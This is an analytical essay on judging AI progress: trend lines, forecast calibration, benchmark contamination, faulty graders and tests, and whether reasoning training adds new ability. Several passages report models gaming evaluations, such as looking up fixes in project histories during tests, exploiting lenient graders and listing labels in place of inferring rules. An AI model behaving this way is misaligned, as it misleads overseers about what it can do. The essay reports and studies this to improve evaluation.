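The choice of date also affects how far ahead a single model appears. *How good is Mythos?* dated other models by their general availability but had to date Mythos Preview by its announcement. If Anthropic had waited two months for a general release, the model's lead over the industry would have nearly disappeared.

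A model can do something new in one area while staying close to the trend on a broad index. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Epoch AI had published a trend based on data up to two days before the launch. Extending that trend back from its November value gives about 165.4 for the launch date. Astra scored 166, about half a point higher, or two to three weeks of progress. But it made a much larger jump on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games, and solved mathematical problems that no AI had solved before.

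### A larger jump in cybersecurity

The case for a jump is stronger in cybersecurity, but it depends on the skill measured. An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the weakness to make the program do something its owner doesn't allow. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them on exploits, into a cyber version of the ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

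A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had pooled several cyber tests and put Mythos Preview less than a month ahead, roughly level with GPT-5.5. The two estimates differ partly because some evaluators had tested an early version of the model, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Epoch AI also found that several of the first tests were nearly saturated, and it could use newer tests that still separated the strongest models.

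All-or-nothing scoring exaggerated one of the best-known results. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best attempt, and GPT-5.5 later completed the attack in two of ten attempts.

Results on exploits in the Firefox browser are more convincing because Anthropic also gave credit for partial control of the program. Opus 4.8 gained at least partial control in 68.8% of trials, compared with 86.8% for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 completed the exploit in 8.8% of trials, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview's advantage was mainly in finishing an attack.

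The advantage also spread quickly. On another exploit test, where models attack the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, Opus 4.8 produced two complete exploits, Opus 5 produced 99 and Mythos 5 produced 132. Anthropic says it didn't deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity, which suggests that much of this ability comes from general improvement.

The evidence on discovering weaknesses is less convincing. At 21 organisations, the number of serious weaknesses on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for the work, so people may simply have searched much harder. In curl, a code library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage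 in discovery may mostly be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which weaknesses matter.

### Surprise as an indicator

A forecast is another baseline for a new result, and can include knowledge a trend line leaves out, such as plans for a larger training run. To make it possible to measure how surprising the result is, the forecaster has to assign probabilities to a range of outcomes rather than give a single number. The result's percentile is then the probability the forecaster gave to that value or a lower one.

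Epoch AI's range for 19 November 2026 has a central value of 168.3 and a 95th percentile of 174.4. If the upper half of the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, a score of 171 would be at about the 77th percentile. The chance of a higher score would be about one in four, so 171 would not be very surprising.

A result at a high percentile of a forecast means little unless the forecaster is well calibrated, which can only be checked with a record of past forecasts. Over many forecasts by a well-calibrated forecaster, outcomes are spread evenly across the percentiles, so about 5% fall above the 95th. If far more do, the forecaster has been underestimating progress or giving ranges that are too narrow.

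The forecaster's calibration can have a large effect on whether a surprising score is good evidence of a breakthrough. Suppose that one period in ten contains a breakthrough, and that a breakthrough produces a score above the 95th percentile of the forecast 80% of the time. If the forecaster is well calibrated for ordinary periods, 5% of those periods also produce such a score, and a surprising score indicates a breakthrough 64% of the time. If the forecaster is overconfident and 30% of ordinary periods produce such a score, the figure drops to 23%, even though the models and their scores could be the same.

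Surprise is more informative when several forecasters with good records share it and a simple extrapolation also misses the result. If a score on the existing trend surprises experts, they probably underestimated the trend. Likewise, people who are disappointed by a score on the trend probably expected too much.

From Mythos Preview's position on Anthropic's index, Todd predicted a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours and an 80% horizon of about 6 hours, and said the 80% figure was a key thing to watch. METR estimated 17.4 and 3.1 hours. Todd's predictions were about twice these central estimates but within METR's wide intervals. METR had tested an early version, so the full model might have done better. The estimated 80% horizon was still more than two and a half times that of Opus 4.6, so the improvement wasn't confined to unreliable successes. This bears on Gary Marcus's objection that a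 50% success rate isn't dependable performance.

Todd also suggested watching whether the next one or two major releases were above trend on the ECI. On the public index, they mostly weren't. The record stayed close to its trend up to June, and Astra was near the trend line in September. An acceleration that looked plausible in spring 2026 had therefore failed one of the tests Todd had set in advance.

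### A list of signs from January 2025

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a slow path, on which AI has no earth-shaking effect by 2035, and a fast path, on which artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive around the end of 2028 if developers are lucky. AGI here means AI that can replace people at more than 95% of economic activity at a reasonable cost. The paper then lists signs of the fast path and predicts major progress on many of them in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

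| Sign of the fast path | Evidence by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models reach superhuman scores on very hard tests, possibly in 2025 | Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in June 2026 | Largely met in mathematics, but late |
| The same training works on tasks without clear right answers | METR found models weaker where work called for judgement | Mostly unmet |
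| Agents stay coherent over several hours of work | METR put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 17.4 hours | Met for software tasks |
| AI makes fewer silly mistakes | In 41 of 886 sampled uses, Mythos 5 stated an unverified guess as fact | Partly met |
| A larger model improves many skills at once, preferably before 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Met about three months late |
| Adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts | Todd puts growth in leading AI companies' revenue at 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026 | Probably met, though heavy users may account for much of it |
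| Developers find at least one major new technique a year | Anthropic credits Mythos Preview's gains to research that it hasn't described | Unclear from outside |

By this count, AI has progressed faster than the slow path but slower than the fast one. That isn't very surprising, because the two paths were meant as the slowest and fastest cases that seemed arguable. The list gives no probabilities, so nobody can work out the percentile of the actual outcome. Some of its criteria, such as whether a model "consistently wows people", are so vague that two people could easily score them differently.

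A sign helps to distinguish the slow path from the fast one only if it is much more likely on one than on the other. Weak judgement in AI is consistent with both. On the slow path, progress stays limited to tasks with clear answers. The fast path also includes a period in which AI is superhuman at self-contained mathematics and coding but still can't set a research agenda, and 2026 looks a lot like that period. AI's performance on long tasks is more informative. On the slow path, problems that take people more than a few hours prove especially hard for AI, but METR's results are evidence against that, at least for software.

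The list's most important question, how much AI is speeding up AI research, is also the hardest for outsiders to answer. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* warned in January 2025 that people outside the leading companies might never see the evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was meaningfully speeding up its work, mostly in engineering and less in research judgement, but hadn't doubled the overall pace. It publishes only some of the measurements behind that claim, for competitive reasons.

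## Separating general gains from gains on one benchmark

Comparing a score with a trend or a forecast shows how unusual it is, but not what caused it. At least five things can raise a score without a general gain in ability, and each needs its own control.

| What raises the score | How it works | Control that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model saw the questions or answers in training | Fresh or altered questions, and probes for memorised text |
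| Training aimed at the test's format | The model learns how to lay out an answer | Show the old model a few worked examples first, or put the same questions in another format |
| A better harness | The model has better tools, or can look up the answer | Run the old and new models in the same harness |
| A larger budget | The model gets more time or more attempts | Compare the models at several equal budgets |
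| Grading errors | The grader accepts wrong answers, or stops rejecting right ones | Have people check a sample of passes and failures, then regrade both models |

The harness alone can change a score substantially, since GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. Time limits also affect scores. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and it scored 82%. With corrected tasks and about four times as long to finish, it scored 92.1%, while GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. Mythos Preview's lead grew from 14 points to 17. It would have been 24 points if Anthropic had changed the conditions only for its own model.

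Automatic graders can be unreliable. A program that compares text may accept "1/2" and reject "0.5". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one, researchers rewrote correct answers in mathematically equivalent forms, and four configurations of widely used graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. In another, changing how the grader extracted the final answer shifted scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. Switching to a better grader can therefore raise scores even when the model has not improved.

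### Fresh questions of matched difficulty

The most direct check for contamination is a new test that is as hard as the old one. OpenAI released GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, in 2021. By 2024 the best models scored above 95% on it, and many researchers suspected that some models had been trained on the test questions. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues paid people to write a matching test, GSM1k, without help from any language model. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to GSM8k's and threw out any problem on which a second person got a different answer, keeping 1,205 of 2,108 problems.

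When people had to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, with the rest from GSM8k, they were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8k problems. GSM1k was therefore about as hard as GSM8k, or slightly easier, so difficulty can't explain a lower score on it.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new test than on GSM8k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, and models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's questions tended to drop further (a rank correlation of 0.6), which suggests memorisation. But the leading models showed almost no drop, and even Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems, so contamination inflated some scores but didn't account for most of the models' performance.

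Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. Mistral probably didn't clean the training data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen them. If so, finding test questions in the training data doesn't prove that they raised the score.

Matched tests are expensive, and they work only until their questions leak. Human competitions supply new problems every year. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven mathematics competitions held in 2025. It found substantial progress and confirmed that contamination had affected older benchmarks. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) applies the same idea to programming. It records when each contest problem was published, so evaluators can test a model only on problems that appeared after its training.

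Nobody adjusts a competition to be as hard as the previous year's, though, so one year's problems may be easier. It is safer to give the old and new models the same contest, provided it took place after both were trained. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, held in late March, meets that condition for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 42.3%, and Mythos Preview, which scored 97.6%. Three AI models graded the proofs, and the lowest grade counted. Two of the graders were Anthropic's, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no errors in 58 of Mythos Preview's 60 solutions. MathArena had given Opus 4.6 a similar score of 47.0%. Memorised problems can't explain this gain, although the contest has only six problems.

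### How much of a gain do two tests share?

Suppose a new model beats an old one on a public test and also takes a fresh test of matched difficulty.

| | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
| Fresh test | 55% | 65% | 10 points |

About 10 points of the 25-point gain appear on both tests, and the other 15 are specific to the public one. The tests don't need to be exactly equally hard for this subtraction to work. If the fresh test is always 5 points harder, both models score 5 points lower on it, and the gap between them stays the same.

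But this result assumes that a point means the same thing on both tests, which percentage scores don't guarantee. On the log-odds scale that METR and Epoch AI use for their curves, the gains are 1.33 and 0.42, so the shared part is 31% rather than 40%. The result also assumes that the tests cover the same mix of skills. If the public test has more geometry and the new model is much better at geometry, some of the 15 points are a real improvement that the fresh test missed.

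The fresh test must be new to both models. If the old model had also memorised part of the public test, its 60% score was already inflated, and the comparison shows only how much more inflated the new model's score is.

Small tests leave both gains uncertain. With 200 questions per test and independent errors, the shared gain of 10 points has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the extra gain of 15 points has a margin of about 13. With 1,000 questions per test, the first margin falls to about 4 points. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows the margins, because an unusually easy or hard set of questions affects both models.

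Finally, the 10-point gain on both tests may not be a gain in ability. A larger budget or a better harness would also raise the scores on both, and using a fresh test can't rule out either explanation, so all four scores have to come from the same setup.

Gupta and Joshi describe a real case similar to the 15-point example. Researchers trained a model on programming problems whose tests accepted some incorrect programs. The model's training reward rose by about 8 points, while its accuracy on separate problems hardly changed.

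### Altering the questions

Evaluators can also change an existing question just enough that a memorised answer would be wrong. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned GSM8k problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered competition problems, in some cases so that the original solution method no longer worked. Changing the required method makes for a more demanding test, because a model that has memorised a method can often cope with new numbers. The main weakness of templates, as Zhang and colleagues point out, is that they cover only a tiny part of the range of possible problems.

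Anthropic used altered questions to check Mythos Preview on CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts from scientific papers. It had filtered the charts out of the training data but found that most of the questions and answers were still in the data as text. So it rewrote 100 questions by hand, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals.

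Anthropic concluded that memorisation probably contributed little to the score. That seems reasonable, but the result also suggests that the altered questions were a little easier, which could hide a small effect of memorisation. Testing a model that had certainly never seen the originals on both sets would show how much easier the altered questions were. The test also had only 100 questions, so the margin of error is several points.

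Some tests can't be altered this way. Anthropic found that its training data contained many of the images from MMMU-Pro, a test based on university exams and textbooks. The company couldn't write enough variants of similar difficulty, so it left the score out of its report.

### Probing for memorised answers

Another approach is to test the model's memory directly. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems, and let them continue. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. Meta's Llama3.1-8B reproduced 3.8% and correctly answered 2.4%.

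Guessing from the style of such problems might explain a few exact completions, but hardly half of them. The researchers also ran the same probe on LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5, and both models completed 0% of them. This comparison makes the evidence of contamination very strong, but it doesn't show how much the memorised text raised the ordinary score, because the model might have solved many of the same problems anyway.

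Programming tests have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from public software projects. A model gets a description of a fault and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a probe in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or details of the task description word for word in some cases. Gemini 3 Flash did so from the task's ID number alone. GPT-5 had seen the answers and could have revealed them, so a second model checked for leaks. The probe shows that contamination exists but, again, doesn't measure how much it raised scores.

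Anthropic tried to estimate how much memorization contributed to Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6, which was 13 points on SWE-bench Verified and 24 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. A Claude model compared every submitted fix with the original and rated how likely it was to have been copied from memory. Removing the suspicious tasks, which made up 8% to 15% of each benchmark, narrowed the lead by at most 3.5 points, so copying whole fixes explains little of the gain. The method would more easily miss subtler help, such as a memorized function name that the hidden tests require.

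Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, without search tools or time to think. The model still got 24.0% right. Some of those answers involved real deduction, and Anthropic considers the figure for short answers, 15.1%, a better upper limit on memorisation. The model's full score was 86.9%, only 3 points higher than the previous model's. A gain that small is weak evidence of greater ability when up to 15 points could come from memory.

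Models can also look up answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories. Hyrax (2026), a software company, reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes. After Cursor sealed the histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the 63% applies to the runs that scored 87.1%, the model could still solve about three-quarters of the tasks for which it had looked up the fix. This is a second-hand account of a company's own test, but it illustrates why the share of copied answers can be much larger than the drop in the score.

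### Random rewards that raised scores

Training experiments provide surprising evidence about benchmark-specific gains. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks normally rewards a model for correct answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, instead rewarded answers at random, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse when trained with random or wrong-answer rewards.

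Even with random rewards, training may on balance strengthen whatever the model was already most likely to write, because the program limits how far a token's probability can rise in one update. In this kind of training, the model answers each question several times, and the program then makes the tokens in rewarded answers more likely and those in the other answers less likely. If the rewards are random, these changes should cancel out on average without the limit, which is typically 1.2 times the token's old probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 hits the limit at 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never holds it back.

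Wu and colleagues think that on MATH-500 this is often a memorised answer. To test their explanation, they trained Qwen on randomly generated arithmetic problems that it couldn't have seen before. Rewarding accurate answers produced steady improvement, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewarding inaccurate answers made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the effect to memorisation.

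Arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways, however, and a habit that helps with varied word problems may not help with a long calculation. Shao and colleagues suggest that one such habit is writing out a small computer program while reasoning, which Qwen often does although it can't run the program. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers that included a program from 65% to over 90%, but this can explain only part of the 21-point gain. If accuracy within each group stayed the same, moving from 65% to 90% would add only about 8 points to the score.

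A third explanation is that the starting score was too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base model did much worse when they wrapped each question in the standard chat format. Much of its apparent gain from training only restored the score it could already reach without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several papers, and argue that training should at least improve scores more than simply showing the untrained model a few examples.

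Later work makes memorisation less convincing as a complete explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ. They calculate that the limit on updates is too weak to teach the model anything by itself and mainly makes it more confident. The QwQ result is weak evidence against contamination, because QwQ comes from the makers of Qwen and the tests were mostly on MATH-500. The Llama result is stronger evidence, because Llama showed little sign of having memorised MATH-500.

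*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens instead of questions, with rewards decided by coin toss. When the random tokens came with an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the outcome was sharply different. The same pattern appeared in Qwen and Llama models. The training prompts contained no maths problems to learn from, so the model must already have been able to do much of the work, or to recall it.

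These explanations are compatible, and how much each contributes probably differs between models. The random reward is a useful control for judging a claimed advance. On MATH-500, rewarding correct answers raised Qwen's score by 29.1 points, which was 7.7 more than the random reward did. The 7.7 points are a much better estimate of what the correct answers contributed. The gap was clearer on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, where the flawed rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Shao and colleagues recommend testing any new training method on several model families.

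### When the test is wrong

Faulty tests can hide progress as well as inflate it. Let FP be the share of wrong answers that a grader accepts and FN the share of right answers that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi use a formula for training rewards that applies equally to test scores:

measured score = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × true score

If a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers (FP) and rejects 20% of correct ones (FN), a rise in the true score from 40% to 90% appears as a rise from 35% to 72.5%, so a gain of 50 points is measured as 37.5. Both kinds of error shrink the measured gain as long as their rates stay the same. But if a model learns to produce the wrong answers that the grader accepts, FP rises. If FP rose from 5% to 50% while the true score stayed at 40%, the measured score would rise from 35% to 62%.

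OpenAI found signs of both effects in SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looked like a slowdown. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to examine 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some hidden tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for, so a correct solution would fail.

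Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% about six weeks later, which means it passed at least 50 or so of the faulty tasks. It may have guessed what the tests required, or remembered it from training. OpenAI found a case of remembering in GPT-5.2, whose written reasoning on one task mentioned a required parameter that it knew from the software's later release notes. Near the top of the scale, the benchmark may therefore have marked some sound solutions as wrong and given credit for remembered ones.

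OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check flagged 200 tasks as broken, while a separate panel of engineers flagged 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written.

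Faulty tasks on SWE-bench Pro can raise scores as well as lower them. For 9.4% of all tasks, the main fault engineers chose most often was weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. If 30% of tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% means the best model passed at least a third of the broken ones. The rise of 57 points is too large for these faults alone to explain, since the same tasks were broken at the start, but the last 10 points or so can't be assumed to show real improvement.

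FrontierMath, the set of very hard mathematics problems, also needed correcting. When Epoch AI launched its hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June 2026. That month, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42% of all problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this version in September. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

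The 5% and the 97.6% aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different sets of problems and the first depended on an answer key with more mistakes. But the correction can't explain much of the rise, so progress on these problems, at least, was real and very large. Suppose 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and correct answers to them were marked wrong. The best model at launch would then have solved two or three of the 29 sound problems, or about 9%. The rise on the corrected test would still be almost 90 points, unless that model was far better at the faulty problems.

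### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A test can have correct answers and fresh questions and still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI attributes many faults in the SWE-bench tests to the fact that programmers wrote the hidden tests to check one particular change, often after long discussions with colleagues, and not as a general standard for solving the problem. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* criticizes such tasks for partly measuring how well a model can guess what a project's maintainers had in mind.

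Reasoning is especially hard to measure. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus describes it as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow logically from one another. Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so a model can score well with flawed steps. Grading proofs, as the olympiad does, comes closer to testing reasoning as Pavlus describes it, but brings back the problem of unreliable graders. Gupta and Joshi report that some AI models used as judges will approve a response that is just a single colon.

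One logic benchmark in the survey shows that models can score well without using the ability being tested. Models had to work out a general rule from labelled examples, but the grader checked only whether the rule gave the right labels for those examples. After reinforcement learning, models often listed the labels one by one instead, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. New tasks of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because listing the labels works equally well on them. Evaluators would have to test each model's rule on examples the model hadn't seen.

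## Whether reasoning training adds ability or makes existing ability dependable

Random rewards could raise Qwen's score only by bringing out something the model could already do. The gains of reasoning models in general may have the same explanation. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may teach a model to solve problems it could never solve before, or it may help the model solve on most attempts what it already solved once in a hundred. Either change raises its score on a single attempt. To tell the two apart, researchers give the model from before this training, usually called the base model, hundreds of attempts at each problem.

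### Counting rare successes

They use pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and estimate it by counting groups of k answers, as Yao and colleagues did for pass^k. If c of the n answers to a problem are correct, and n is at least k:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k that contain no correct answer. With two correct answers out of ten and k = 4, 70 of the 210 possible groups contain none, so pass@4 is 67%. Using the observed 20% success rate directly would give 59%. This shortcut tends to underestimate pass@k, although it tends to overestimate pass^k.

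A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99^256). If training raised its success rate from 1% to 90%, pass@1 would rise by 89 points but pass@256 by only about 8.

A trained model can solve fewer problems than its base model when k, the number of attempts per problem, is large. In a hypothetical case, the base model has a 1% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the trained model has an 80% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. With enough attempts, the base model would solve more than the half that the trained model can solve.

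| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@69 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 15% | 50% | 92% |
| Trained model | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Most users would want the trained model, although it can solve only half as many problems.

A model with a pass@k of zero on a problem may still have some chance of solving it. Even after 1,024 failures in a row, its success rate could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

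### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they used six benchmarks to test Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, along with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. Both versions got the same instructions, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

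The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts, was small, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for school students, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Results were similar on programming and visual tasks.

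Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The trained model scored well above its base model at every k, so the test can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve.

However, the loss at large k was often tiny. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a Qwen model with six algorithms. On 821 new problems, the base model's pass@256 was 69.1%, and the six trained models scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, with three slightly above the base. This is stronger evidence that the training didn't widen the range of problems the model could solve than that the training narrowed it. A later replication on Qwen3-14B, in *What Broke & Why* (2026), also provides only weak evidence of narrowing. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, which would be a difference of one problem on a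 30-problem test.

### Replies to the large-k test

One reply is that the training was too short. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL, which trained for longer and reported a wider range on puzzles its base model did badly on. But when Yue and colleagues extended their own training from 150 to 450 steps, pass@256 on new problems fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. They used only 2,000 training problems, so by the end the model had seen each one nearly 30 times. Over the extra steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems and by 3 on new ones, which looks a lot like overfitting, so their result doesn't settle what long training on varied problems would do.

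Another reply is that base models reach some right answers by faulty reasoning, and hundreds of attempts give them many chances to do so. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if another AI model judged its reasoning correct as well as its answer. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its base model at every number of attempts (k) up to 1,024.

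The result depends on the judge. A lenient judge would probably help the base model, which has more lucky answers that it could accept. A judge that marks down untidy but sound reasoning would hurt the base model. Yue and colleagues had checked some reasoning by hand. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, and for five of six on AIME 2024. These samples are small, but lucky guesses also can't explain the programming results, because a wrong program rarely passes all the tests.

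Wen and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that rewarding right answers makes sound reasoning more frequent if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. The base model must already produce some sound reasoning for this to work, so the proof supports a gain in dependability more than the addition of new ability. In practice, better reasoning isn't guaranteed. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding answers alone doesn't ensure that a model's written reasoning can be checked or that its answer depends on that reasoning.

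The best evidence for new ability comes from tasks that the base model never solves. Sun and colleagues adapted a 2010 computer game about sorting robots into a programming task with a new language that no model could have seen before. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters made 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems and solved none. Ordinary training taught it nothing because there were no successful attempts to reinforce. So the researchers first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, which raised the rate of complete solutions above zero, though it stayed below 1%. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

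The base model may have had a tiny chance of success, but it's hard to describe the training as making an existing solution dependable. The partial credit mattered, though, and many tasks offer none.

Other claims of new ability have weaker evidence. In *KARL* (2026), a trained agent's best result in two attempts beat its base model's best in sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model lacks an ability, since a model with a 1% success rate has only a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in that many. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained with a different objective solved three AIME 2025 problems that neither the base model nor a conventionally trained one solved.

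### Studies that control the earlier training

Nobody outside the company that built an ordinary model knows what data was used in pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. A solution that looks new may therefore have been in that data. Several recent studies avoid this problem by training small models from scratch on data that the researchers generated.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue (a different Yue) pretrained models on word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They graded every step, so a correct answer reached through wrong steps didn't count. On problems of these lengths, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. When they instead used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, pass@128 rose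 on those problems and on ones with up to 20. The gain disappeared when the training problems were much too hard. This dependence on difficulty would explain much of the disagreement, because Yue and colleagues mostly tested school and competition mathematics, which pretraining probably covers heavily.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model on single steps that replace a string of letters with a shorter or longer one, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts per problem, while the trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Its new ability was to merge several steps into one valid step, and the pretraining data contained no examples of this.

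These problems were hard because the step-by-step solution didn't fit into the 256 tokens the model could write. With a higher limit, a base model might have solved some of them step by step, although it solved only 62.5% of the problems at the easiest level, where that solution did fit. Merging the steps is still a new procedure. Qwen3-4B learned similar shortcuts for simplifying logical circuits after researchers taught it only the single steps. The content of pretraining made a large difference. If the shortening steps had appeared there mostly one at a time and not in runs, the model never reliably learned to merge them.

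Whether a model learns a rare solution also depends on how many attempts it makes during training. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models on puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest but a hammer is the better choice after a few failures. They calculated in advance how many groups of attempts at the same puzzle would contain at least one success with the hammer, in effect by adding up pass@k over all the groups. A run had an even chance of learning to switch tools with about 35 such groups, a one-in-ten chance with 10 and a nine-in-ten chance with 80. Nearly every run learned to switch on either all nine kinds of obstacle or none.

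When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the pretraining data, all 90 runs failed. At the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four to eight times as much training. Researchers who stopped at the original budget would have concluded that reinforcement learning couldn't teach the switch.

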